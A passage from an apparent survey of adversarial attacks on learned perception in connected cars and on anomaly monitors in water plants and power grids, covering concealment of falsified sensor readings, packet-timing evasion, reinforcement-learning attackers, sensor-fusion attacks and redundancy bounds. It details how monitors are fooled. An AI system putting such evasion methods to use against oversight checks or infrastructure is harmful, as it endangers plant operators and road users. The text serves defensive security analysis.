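A single attacker can also defeat a trust score by lying rarely. Many such scores take the form

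trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* counts the reports that other evidence supports and *b* those it contradicts, each starting at 1. Suppose a vehicle reports 20 objects in each of ten frames and one of them is always fake. It has then made 190 true reports and 10 false ones, which gives a trust of 191/202, or 0.95. Watching for longer does not help, because the true reports accumulate nineteen times as fast. If the receiver keeps a separate account for the fake object, the trust in that account is 1/12, or 0.08.

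Liu and colleagues built their defence, SABER, on this idea. It keeps a separate score for each object about which a vehicle seems persistently wrong, and the lowest score limits how much that vehicle is trusted. They compared it with MATE, an earlier system that pools all the evidence about each vehicle. When vehicles shared finished detections and the attacker invented one object, MATE flagged 11% of attackers and 10% of honest vehicles, which is barely better than guessing. SABER flagged every attacker and 5.6% of honest vehicles. Its advantage was smaller when the attacker erased objects. SABER then flagged 90% of attackers and 3.5% of honest vehicles, while MATE flagged 97% and 14.5%.

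In the same experiments, the older defences ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged honest vehicles about as often as attackers when the attack used feature maps to invent one object. ROBOSAC flagged 1.9% of each group, and LUCIA flagged about 27%. LUCIA caught 91% of attackers when they used a different attack that disturbs the whole map.

SABER also depends on excluding a vehicle's own reports from the evidence used to judge it. When the researchers included those reports, detection of fake objects fell from 100% to zero at the same trust threshold. A different threshold could restore detection, but only with more false alarms.

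It is weak against brief attacks and in places that few vehicles can see. An attack that lasts one or two frames may end before enough evidence accumulates, and an attacker who keeps changing targets spreads the evidence thinly. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed place, the receiver has only two conflicting reports to compare.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

Most of these defences look for fake or missing objects. Zhang, Zhang and Mao instead changed where real cars appeared to be. In each frame, the attacker makes a car near the victim appear at most half a metre from its true position.

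The occupancy maps miss a real car reported half a metre to the side of its true position because the defence ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. It ignores them because small errors in timing and position make honest vehicles disagree too. If the car is 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the sideways shift places only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres of car on ground that other vehicles report as free. Inventing the same car on an empty road places 7.2 square metres there, which is well above the threshold.

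Defences that compare whole feature maps miss the shift because it is local. The attack changes around 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 cells, less than 0.04%. Under LUCIA, the attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. ROBOSAC and MATE match boxes that overlap, so they treat the shifted box as a correct report of the same car. SABER would probably do the same, because it accepts a match when the area two boxes share is at least 30% of the total area they cover, and in the example above it is 57%.

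A position error of half a metre becomes dangerous when the tracker and predictor amplify it, as they did the shifted boxes in the patch attack by Jia and colleagues. Suppose a car in the next lane appears 0, 0.25 and 0.5 metres too close in three successive frames, a tenth of a second apart. Its apparent sideways speed is 2.5 metres per second. A predictor that extends this motion for two seconds places the car another 5 metres over, right across the victim's lane. Real trackers smooth their measurements, so the effect is smaller. In the study, the shifts produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which the predictor enlarged to between 3 and 5 metres.

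In a closed-loop simulator, the researchers tried moving a car into the victim's lane and moving an obstacle out of it:

- In 9 of 12 runs (75%), the victim braked on a clear road. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second.
- In 4 of 10 runs (40%), the victim reacted late to a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

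With so few runs, the true rates could be anywhere from about 43% to 95% for needless braking and from 12% to 74% for late braking. The simulated scenes also contained only two connected vehicles, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third vehicle could contradict the false data. Adding honest vehicles might not have changed the results much, though, since it weakened the attack only slightly in separate single-frame tests.

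The researchers also applied the attack to existing driving data, in which the victim could not react. They counted a case as dangerous if the moved car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases on simulated data, depending on the perception model and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7% to 11% on recordings from real vehicles. The abstract's figure of "up to 50%" comes from the simulated data.

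At a false-positive rate of 5%, three existing defences did little better than chance at detecting these attacks. The occupancy maps caught at most about 13% of them, and LUCIA and MADE caught between 4% and 9%.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the perception model but not of the tracker, predictor or planner. This is plausible when every vehicle runs the same model, because the attacker can study their own copy. In a mixed network, an attack developed on one model successfully moved the target in 87.5% of single-frame tests against another. The study covers only driving software built as separate stages, and its perception models came from academic research. Commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

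### Checking one object at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a defence called PoseGuard. It first picks out the objects that could affect the car's planned path. If the car's own sensors and the combined data disagree about one of them, PoseGuard compares the vehicles' feature maps only within that object's box, rather than averaging over the whole map. A change to 50 cells stands out much more among a few hundred cells than among 140,000.

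At a false-positive rate of 5%, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks on simulated data and 49% to 53% on the real recordings. It also flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. That false-positive rate is high for a check that runs ten times a second. If errors were independent from frame to frame, each object that reached the final step would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The first two steps should keep most objects from reaching it, but the main comparison with other defences used the final step alone.

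PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker exaggerates. Honest vehicles report the car's true position, so the attacker sends unusually large values to outweigh their reports, and PoseGuard detects the unusual size. According to the paper, an attacker must either exaggerate and risk detection or hold back and fail to shift the car's apparent position reliably.

Judging by the paper's figures, holding back seems a good option for an attacker. When the attacker did not exaggerate, the single-frame attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of attempts. On the real recordings, restraint reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 58% and the detection rate from 80.5% to 9%. The researchers did not test the restrained version over several frames, so nobody yet knows whether it would make a car brake.

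A simpler defence would be for a car to ignore other vehicles' data about anything it can see well for itself. The moved cars were close to the victim, so this rule should block many of these attacks. Zhang, Zhang and Mao say that nobody has found a reliable way to apply it without losing useful data about hidden objects.

### Data that the receiver cannot check

Even a perfect version of that rule would not protect data about the hidden objects. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the most useful shared data are also the hardest to check, because they describe places the receiver cannot see. Their earlier Pretend Benign attack exploited this by sending accurate data about places the victim could see and false data about the rest. It needed full access to the victim's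 model and worked poorly on other models.

The new version removes that requirement. The attacker develops the attack on substitute models and never queries the victim's model, although the victim must still accept feature maps in a compatible format. The attack passed ROBOSAC and another consistency check nearly 100% of the time.

Lin and colleagues counter this attack by checking over time for objects that suddenly appear, jump or vanish, and combining this evidence with a trust score for each sender. They report that this method detects more than 90% of such attacks. An attacker who gave a false object a smooth, believable history would presumably be harder to catch.

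Researchers disagree about how dangerous false data is when it describes areas a vehicle can't see for itself. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that it rarely matters, because those areas tend to be far away. In a typical case they examined, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a simulated car turned left across traffic with its view of an oncoming vehicle blocked. When they removed that vehicle from the data the car used to avoid obstacles, the two collided. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in less than a second and a half, so that distance leaves little margin in such a turn.

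## How are learned monitors in factories and power grids deceived?

Unlike a connected car, which can check some of the data it receives against its own sensors, the monitor in a water plant usually gets all its data over the plant's network and has no independent way to check it. An attacker on that network can therefore damage equipment and falsify the readings that would reveal the damage.

### Inside a plant

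Sensors in a water plant measure tank levels, flows, pressures and acidity. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. The controllers also send data to a supervisory computer, the SCADA system, where operators follow the whole process. A learned anomaly detector can check the same data and raise an alarm when something looks abnormal. Other learned monitors examine the network traffic instead.

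Researchers rarely get to attack a working plant, so they use testbeds and recordings. The best known is SWaT in Singapore, a working water treatment system that produces five gallons (about 19 litres) a minute. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes it as significantly smaller than a city's plant. According to *DAICS* (2020), the SWaT recordings contain 25 sensor readings and 26 pump and valve states for every second of 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven of those days, and researchers launched 36 attacks over the other four, some of them intended to overflow tanks or burst pipes.

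### Detection by reconstruction

In reconstruction-based detection, a neural network learns to reproduce the plant's readings. Engineers train it only on normal operation, so they don't need examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant. In use, the network takes the current readings *x*₁ … *xₙ* and produces its own version of them, *x̂*₁ … *x̂ₙ*. The detector then calculates the average squared difference:

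error = [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*xₙ* − *x̂ₙ*)²] / *n*

The network reproduces familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. One common threshold is the level that the error exceeded only 0.5% of the time in training.

Suppose four flow meters along one pipe normally agree, and the network rebuilds each reading as the average of all four. The alarm threshold is 0.01. An attacker diverts water just before the last meter and tries several ways to hide it:

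| What the detector receives | Four readings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True readings during the attack | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Yesterday's readings replayed on two meters | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Yesterday's readings replayed on all four | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the last reading falsified | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 |

Replaying old data on two of the four meters doubles the monitor's error, because the old flow readings don't match the current readings from the other two. An attacker can avoid detection by replaying old data on all four meters, or by changing a single reading to agree with the rest.

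### Hiding an attack in the readings

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on two water distribution datasets. BATADAL is simulated and has 43 readings every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a physical testbed, and they used 82 of its readings, taken every second.

They compared replay with two more careful methods. In the white-box method, the attacker knows the detector and repeatedly adjusts whichever reading fits worst until the error falls below the threshold. In the black-box method, the attacker records normal traffic and trains a neural network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, without querying the detector.

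The table gives the detector's recall, which here means the share of time steps under attack that it flagged.

| Readings the attacker can change | Method | BATADAL (simulated) | WADI (testbed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One controller's | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
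| One controller's | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replaying only some of the readings can help an attacker evade detection, so defenders cannot count on partial replay exposing an attack. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but that describes only one set of BATADAL tests. In those tests, partial replay raised the detector's recall until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 readings. Replaying a single controller's readings on BATADAL lowered recall to 0.36, and on WADI partial replay could help the attacker with as few as three readings.

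The careful methods were more reliable. On WADI, the white-box attacker reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing just four of the 82 readings. The black-box attacker reduced it to 0.24 using only 16 hours of recorded normal operation.

The black-box method also transferred to two other types of neural network. Detectors for the same plant have to learn the same physical relationships, so they all tend to classify readings that fit those relationships as normal.

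Erba and colleagues also ran a live test on the WADI testbed. They disturbed the process in five ways, and the detector flagged four of them. When they added either form of concealment, it flagged none. The black-box method took about five milliseconds to calculate each set of false readings, well within the detector's ten-second sampling interval. However, the researchers simulated the interception of the readings and let the attacker change all of them, so the test did not cover an attacker confined to one controller.

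Even when attacks were not concealed, the detector missed about a third of the attack time in the WADI recordings and wrongly flagged 1% of normal time, or about 14 minutes a day. In seven quiet hours before the live test, it raised two ten-minute false alarms, which took up nearly 5% of that time.

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, used the SWaT recordings to study a detector built on an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), the attacker could hide real attacks by compromising an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors. This also required full knowledge of the detector, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

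### Changing when packets arrive

Monitors that examine traffic usually divide it into short periods called windows. In the *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* experiments, each window lasted two seconds. For each connection, the monitor calculated five statistics per window, including the number of packets and the average gap between them. A classifier trained on examples of normal and malicious traffic then labelled the window.

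Ennaji and colleagues attack the division of traffic into time windows. The attacker sends some packets slightly early or late, so that they fall into a neighbouring window. Six packets in one window might become four there and two in the next, which changes the numbers the classifier receives. The packets' contents and order stay the same, and the attacker never shifts a packet by more than the connection's usual variation in timing. The attacker doesn't need to query the monitor or record anyone else's traffic.

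The researchers tested the attack on recordings from two industrial testbeds, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The table gives selected results for shifts of up to one second. Each figure is the share of previously detected windows that the monitor missed under attack. Random forest and XGBoost are classifiers that combine many decision trees.

| Malicious traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
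|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, web attacks | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | about 0% | 0% |

The attack works only if a connection spans several windows and has packets near the boundaries. The two denial-of-service rows differ so much partly because the DataSense version is a slow attack that holds connections open with so few packets that moving them can empty a window. The monitor keeps no record of an empty window, and the figures above include it as a success for the attacker. But the packets are now in an adjacent window, where the monitor may still flag them, so 96% probably overstates how often the attack would go undetected.

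Larger timing shifts are also easier to detect. On the backdoor traffic, a check that compared packets' actual and expected timing missed 92% of attacks that shifted packets by at most a tenth of a second, but only 34% of those allowed shifts of up to a full second. A monitor that runs such a check limits the attacker to small shifts, which confuse the classifier less.

Earlier timing attacks were more successful but needed more preparation. Ennaji and colleagues cite TANTRA, which learned the timing of normal traffic from recordings of the target network and imitated it. It evaded ordinary network monitors 99.99% of the time on average across eight attacks. The attack by Ennaji and colleagues needs no such recordings, but they have not yet tried it on live traffic in a plant.

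### An attacker that learns by trial and error

Delaying packets can also disturb the process itself. If a command to close a valve arrives late, too much liquid enters the tank, and the controller has to correct the mixture. One late command may be harmless, but repeated corrections wear out valves and reduce product quality.

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, trained an attacker to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Their attacker consists of two such programs. One decides when to act and how long the delay should be, and the other chooses which packets to delay. They share a reward of the form

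reward = α × disruption + β × (1 − detectability)

A large α makes the attacker aggressive, and a large β makes it cautious. The main experiments used α = 0.55 and β = 0.45. The researchers trained the programs in simulation and tested them on a physical testbed with industrial controllers, where liquid from two reservoirs flowed into a mixing tank. A cautious strategy made the process miss its targets by about 3% on average, and a more aggressive one by about 9%.

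Five kinds of neural network monitored the testbed, with a recall of 0.84 to 0.99 when an attacker delayed packets at random. The trained attacker was much harder to detect, especially when it had inside knowledge. In the grey-box case, it knew what kinds of detector the plant used, but not their settings or training data.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on the attacks that the trained attacker produced. Erba and colleagues had ruled out this kind of defence for reconstruction-based detectors, because the defender has no attack examples to train on. An automated attacker can supply them. These are the results for the cautious strategy:

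| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall before retraining | Recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Grey-box | 0.28–0.37 | 0.43–0.50 |
| White-box | 0.001 or less | 0.05–0.07 |

Retraining helped most against the grey-box attacker and hardly at all against the white-box one. In the black-box case, recall stayed the same, but the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 51% to between 58% and 61%. The black-box result before retraining was worse than its recall suggests. If half of the test data came from attacks, a detector that flagged 70% of the data at random would have had about the same recall and share of correct alarms.

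Pasikhani and colleagues also combined several detectors and added other defences. The best combination, which included a detector trained by reinforcement learning, had an average recall of 0.52 across the different attacks, meaning it missed nearly half of the malicious activity.

One recall figure in the paper can't be right, because it doesn't fit the precision and combined score printed beside it, and an appendix table contains leftover chatbot markup. Neither problem affects the broad pattern in the table above. Natural variation in mixing and filtration processes is enough to mask the attack's small delays, but in fast motion control or a safety system, a delay of even a few milliseconds may be noticeable.

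### False data in a power grid

Grid operators cannot measure everything in their network, and some meters give wrong readings. Control-room software therefore combines many measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, a process called state estimation. It also looks for measurements that do not fit that picture.

Suppose 100 megawatts enter a substation and leave on two lines carrying 60 and 40. If an attacker raises the first line's reading to 80, the outgoing power no longer matches the incoming power, and the software can flag the conflict. If the attacker also raises the incoming reading to 120, the readings balance again, and the operator believes the first line carries a third more power than it does.

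The same reasoning applies to a whole network. In a simplified linear model, the measurements *z* depend on the grid's state *x* through a known matrix *H*, so that *z* = *Hx* plus some noise. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that fits best and checks the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values:

residual = *z* − *Hx̂*

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the measurements. With the usual least-squares method, the estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

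(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

Because the attack leaves the residual unchanged, no threshold on the residual can reveal it. The attacker must know enough about *H* and control every measurement that *Hc* changes, so protecting a few well-chosen meters can block many such attacks.

A learned detector trained to recognise normal states might flag heavy demand at three in the morning even when all the measurements agree. But an attacker can evade this check too by choosing a false state that would be normal for the time of day, much as the careful methods evaded detection on the water data. False meter readings can also distort learned demand forecasts. If they make demand look lower than it is, operators may schedule too little generation.

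Researchers have also trained attackers on simulated grids. A grid must balance generation and demand, or its frequency drifts and equipment may disconnect to avoid damage. Pasikhani and colleagues describe work by Mohamed and Kundur, whose reinforcement-learning attacker disrupts frequency control by falsifying data and switching loads on and off. A similar attacker by Shereen, Kazari and Dán falsifies the signals that adjust power stations' output. Both attackers target frequency control rather than learned forecasts or estimators, and simulations may leave out much of what would happen on a working grid.

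Timing also matters in power grids, where some sensors use GPS to timestamp their measurements so that operators can compare distant places at the same instant. Ennaji and colleagues describe an attack, published in 2013, that uses false GPS signals to corrupt those timestamps. The measured values stay correct, but the software compares values from different moments, which makes it worse at detecting and locating faults.

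### How realistic is the access?

All the attacks on plant monitors require an attacker who is already inside the network. Such access is difficult but realistic to get. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, falsified the sensor readings that would have exposed it. Many plants also contain decades-old equipment that cannot authenticate or encrypt its messages.

What the attacker needs after entry varies a good deal:

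- The attack that moves packets between windows needs only a compromised device that sends its own traffic, and a good guess at how the monitor divides time.
- Hiding a disturbance from a reconstruction-based detector requires control of readings on their way to the supervisory computer. Control of one controller's readings can be enough.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker needs a position from which it can delay messages between a controller and its valves. It also needs a simulation close enough to the real process to learn in.
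- The white-box results require the detector's internal settings as well, which an outsider would rarely have. An attacker can't easily discover them by experiment either, because a failed test on a live detector may raise the alarm.

Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent attackers from falsifying readings on the network, though it would somewhat hinder normal operation. It would not help if the attacker had taken over the computer that runs the detector. Authentication alone would not prevent delays either, since a late message can still carry a valid signature. The receiver would also have to check when the message was sent.

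Attackers who get inside a plant's systems may still fail to cause damage. When researchers designed attacks on SWaT by hand, some had less effect than intended and others had none, because the plant's processes interact in complicated ways. Umer and colleagues tried to automate the design of attacks by searching recordings of the 36 original attacks for combinations of pump, valve and flow states that might disrupt the plant. They found 117,960 candidates.

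Far fewer of these candidates are proven attacks. Of the first 15 that Umer and colleagues list from their testbed trials, 11 disturbed the process, three matched what the plant was already doing, and one had no visible effect. The method also needs recordings of earlier attacks on the same plant, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

This search and the reinforcement-learning attacker both suggest that automation can reduce the expertise an attacker needs after entry. The researchers gave their attackers the access they needed, so neither study tested whether AI agents make breaking in easier. The results also can't show how many real intruders would gain that access.

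## When does redundancy hold against an attacker?

An attacker who can deceive one detector or falsify one reading may still face a second. How much the second helps depends on how often the two fail together.

Suppose a car has two detectors that look for pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. In practice fog or a dirty windscreen can affect both. Engineers often allow for such common-cause failures by assuming that they make up a fixed share of the total, written β. If each detector misses with probability *p*, the joint miss rate is

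β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The two detectors now miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. A third detector would hardly help, because the common cause would make it fail too.

The rate of one in 1,000 does not apply to adversarial inputs. Suppose such an input fools the first detector with probability 0.9 and, if it does, fools the second with probability 0.6. Both detectors then fail in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of attacks. Adding the second detector reduces accidental misses by a factor of ten, even allowing for common causes of failure, but reduces successful attacks by a factor of less than two. Three independent attempts would raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once back to about 90%.

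The rule for combining the detectors also matters, and Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) describe several in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*. Under an OR rule, the car registers an object if either detector finds it. An attacker must then fool both detectors to hide a pedestrian, but only one to invent a pedestrian. An AND rule, which requires both detectors to agree, has the opposite weakness. With three detectors and a rule that any two must agree, an attacker has to fool two in either case.

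### Why two models make the same mistake

The earlier example of a linear detector, in which pixel changes matched to the signs of the weights lowered the score by 2, also shows why attacks transfer. Now give the same image to a second linear detector whose weights have the same sizes. Its score falls by

2 × (2*q* − 1)

where *q* is the share of pixels whose weights have the same sign in both detectors. If the signs are unrelated, *q* is 0.5 and the effects cancel. If *q* is 0.8, the score falls by 1.2, which is enough to turn a score of +1 negative.

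Two detectors that recognise pedestrians have to respond to many of the same features, so their weights will tend to agree more often than chance. Training them on the same public data or building them on the same pre-trained network probably increases this agreement. This is only an intuition for deep networks, but Erba and colleagues reasoned similarly about plant monitors, which must all learn the same physical relationships.

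Measured transfer rates vary widely. In the studies already described, the rate was 40.9% between two digit classifiers, 87.5% between two cooperative perception models in 2026, and 6.67% from public sign detectors to commercial cars. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured an average of about 75% between systems that combine camera and LiDAR. If these rates replaced the 0.6 in the example, both detectors would fail in 6% to 79% of attacks. The experiments differ too much to average meaningfully, so a designer would have to measure the rate for the actual pair of models.

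### Fooling the camera and the LiDAR together

Using sensors that work on different physical principles should reduce the overlap. Cao and colleagues point out that this approach assumes an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once, so at least one correct source always remains. That seemed reasonable in 2021 because a sticker changes the colours that a camera records but barely affects a LiDAR's distance measurements, and nobody had shown that the laser pulses used against LiDAR could also fool a camera's detector.

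However, an object's shape affects both sensors. Cao and colleagues started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface until software that combined simulated camera images and LiDAR scans no longer detected it. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken.

They tested the method on two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, using three types of object in 100 recorded scenes each. The method succeeded more than 91% of the time. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

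The evidence from physical tests is more limited. A LiDAR mounted on a vehicle missed the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the test of both sensors together used a miniature scene, where the object evaded detection 85% to 90% of the time. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the software, although the 75% transfer rate suggests that knowledge of a similar system may be enough.

The attacked systems did not use radar to detect the object, so a separate emergency brake that relied on radar might still have stopped the car. Cao and colleagues discount this protection, citing a study in which such brakes failed to prevent 60% of crashes. By that figure, the brakes would still prevent 40% of crashes, which makes them a useful second layer.

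A later attack, the "frustum attack" published by Hallyburton and colleagues in 2022, targeted only the LiDAR. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), it defeated all eight perception algorithms it was tested on, including some that combined camera and LiDAR. The attacker needed no knowledge of the algorithms' internals.

The attack works because a single camera measures direction well but distance badly. If the attacker places false laser points in line with a real car but at a different distance, the camera still confirms that there is a car in that direction. The two sensors provide redundant evidence that the car exists, but only the LiDAR measures its distance accurately. Counting sensors therefore overstates the protection, so a designer needs to count the independent measurements of each quantity that matters.

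Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, considered an attacker who deceives the two sensors separately but makes the false data match, so that both show the same nonexistent object in the same place. They simulated the attack by copying cars and pedestrians from other recordings into the data for 400 scenes, without building any attack equipment. The perception software accepted the false objects in 342 of the scenes (85.5%).

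This result is weak evidence that the attack would work on a road, because it assumes that both deceptions succeed perfectly and reach the car within the same fraction of a second. Even a good detector should accept most of these objects, since their data was copied from real ones. Still, the result illustrates that cross-checking two sensors cannot expose false data on which they agree.

Researchers have tested combined sensors far less than single ones. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only six that targeted the fusion stage. Sixteen of the studies proposed combining sensors as a defence, but they found that none gave experimental evidence that this would stop the attacks described.

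### When one sensor does most of the work

A system can have two sensors and still depend almost entirely on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recorded driving data to test five research models that combine a camera with radar, attacking one sensor at a time. The table compares the strongest vertical blur on the camera with radar distances that were wrong by 200%. A lower detection score or a higher depth error means worse performance.

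| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection score | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +116% and +175% (two sets of results) | +21% |
| DORN | Depth error | +333% | +17% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +412% | +13% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. A camera image is dense and a radar scan is sparse, so the models take most of their information from the image. The object detectors usually look for objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. Radar can improve the estimated position of an object the camera has found, but it can do little to add one the camera has missed.

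This filtering protects the models from false radar data, but it also makes radar a poor backup. When the researchers removed 70% of the radar points, CRN's detection score fell by only 3%. Because CRN relies so little on radar, radar is unlikely to compensate when the camera fails.

Even the mildest vertical blur raised the depth error of Cam&mmWave by 251%, the figure given in the study's text, and that of the other two depth models by 37% to 104%. None of these attacks was tailored to the model, so a carefully designed radar attack might do more harm than those in the table.

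### Triton

In 2017, attackers used malware now called Triton against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This is the best-known attack on redundant safety equipment in a working plant, and it involved no machine-learned components. Such a safety system is separate from the plant's ordinary controls and shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. This one used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so that one processor can fail without affecting safety.

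FireEye, the security company whose Mandiant unit investigated, published a technical account that December. The attackers had gained remote access to the workstation from which engineers program the safety controllers. Triton could communicate with the controllers as the genuine engineering software does, and could read and rewrite their programs. Having three processors gave little protection because they are meant to run the same program, so anyone who can install a program on the controller can install it on all three.

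Redundancy did help after that. Some of the controllers shut the process down, which led the plant's owner to investigate. FireEye traced the shutdown to a check that had found a mismatch between the program code on the redundant processors. It concluded that the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by accident while trying to develop a way to cause physical damage.

The comparison detected a mistake by the attackers. If they had made the same change correctly on all three processors, the comparison would presumably have found no discrepancy. A physical key switch on the controllers, which can block reprogramming, is a simpler safeguard and might have been more effective. FireEye advised operators not to leave the switch in the programming position.

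### How many honest channels are enough?

Redundancy can withstand an attack if the attacker controls few enough of the channels. Mathematicians have worked out the limit for several kinds of system, each under its own assumptions.

The simplest case is a majority vote. A system needs at least 2*f* + 1 channels to get the right answer when *f* of them are corrupt, because the *f* + 1 uncorrupted channels can then outvote the rest. Three channels tolerate one corrupt channel, and five tolerate two.

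For numerical readings, the median does the same job. If two uncompromised gauges on a tank read 2.0 and 2.1 metres and an attacker makes the third read 9, the median is 2.1. Whatever value the attacker chooses, the median stays between the two uncompromised readings.

This bound assumes that the voter is secure and that every channel outside the attacker's control gives the right answer. An attacker can break the second assumption with an adversarial input, without controlling any channel. If a doctored sign fools three of five detectors, the majority is wrong even though all five are working as designed, so *f* has to include every channel that the same input can fool.

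In systems with no central voter, the computers must reach agreement by exchanging messages, and a corrupt computer can send different messages to different recipients. Reaching agreement despite this is the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named in a 1982 paper. Without digital signatures, agreement despite *f* corrupt computers requires at least 3*f* + 1 computers in total.

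Three computers cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is compromised. Suppose C sends an order to A and B about a valve. A receives "open", but B reports having received "close". A cannot tell whether C sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting what it received. Because C may be uncompromised, A must obey it and open the valve. But if C did send conflicting orders, B will obey C for the same reason and close the valve, so the two uncompromised computers disagree.

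A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If C is honest, A receives the true order from C and again from at least one of the other two, so the true order has a majority. If C is the liar, A, B and D are all honest. They share what they received, so they end up with the same three messages and can apply the same rule to them.

The bound assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that each computer can identify the sender of each message. If C had to sign its orders, A and B could show each other the conflicting versions and expose C, so three computers would be enough. However, honest computers, or honest vehicles sharing data, can still agree on a false sensor reading.

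A third bound covers sensors that measure different things. Their readings over time can be combined with a physical model of the system to work out its full state. Control engineers call a system observable if its sensors provide enough information for this. When up to *s* sensors may be corrupt, the state of a noiseless linear system can be recovered only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed.

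For example, a cart might move along a track at a constant but unknown speed, with one corrupt sensor somewhere on board. The cart's state consists of its position and speed.

- With three speed sensors and two position sensors, the cart has five sensors but cannot be sure of its position. If the two position sensors disagree, the speed sensors cannot settle which one was right about where it started.
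- With three position sensors and no speed sensors, the cart can recover both. Two honest sensors always agree on the position, and successive positions give the speed.

The first design fails the test because removing both position sensors leaves only speed readings. The second passes because any one position sensor is enough.

The factor of two arises because an attacker can make a false state fit the readings as well as the true one. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2*s* sensors. If half of those 2*s* sensors fit one state and half fit the other, either half could be the corrupt one, and no calculation can determine which. This cannot happen if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. Two states that each fit the readings of all but at most *s* sensors must agree on all but at most 2*s*, and the remaining sensors are enough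 to determine a single state.

Merely detecting an attack is easier, since the system only has to stay observable after any *s* sensors are removed. The attack on power-grid estimates described earlier goes undetected because the attacker controls enough meters to violate even this weaker condition.

The bound assumes an exact model, readings without noise and a fixed set of corrupt sensors. Real sensors are noisy, so an attacker can hide small errors in the noise, and engineers can usually limit the error in the estimate but not eliminate it. Finding the corrupt sensors can also take a lot of computing. If five of 20 sensors are corrupt, a simple search may have to check up to 15,504 combinations.

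### What diversity buys

All three bounds become useless if one attack can corrupt every channel, so designers try to make the channels different. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to do this in cars. One channel can measure distance with stereo cameras and another with LiDAR. A single network that maps images directly to steering can run alongside a conventional detector, tracker and planner. A car can also confirm the colour of a traffic light using a radio signal from the light itself.

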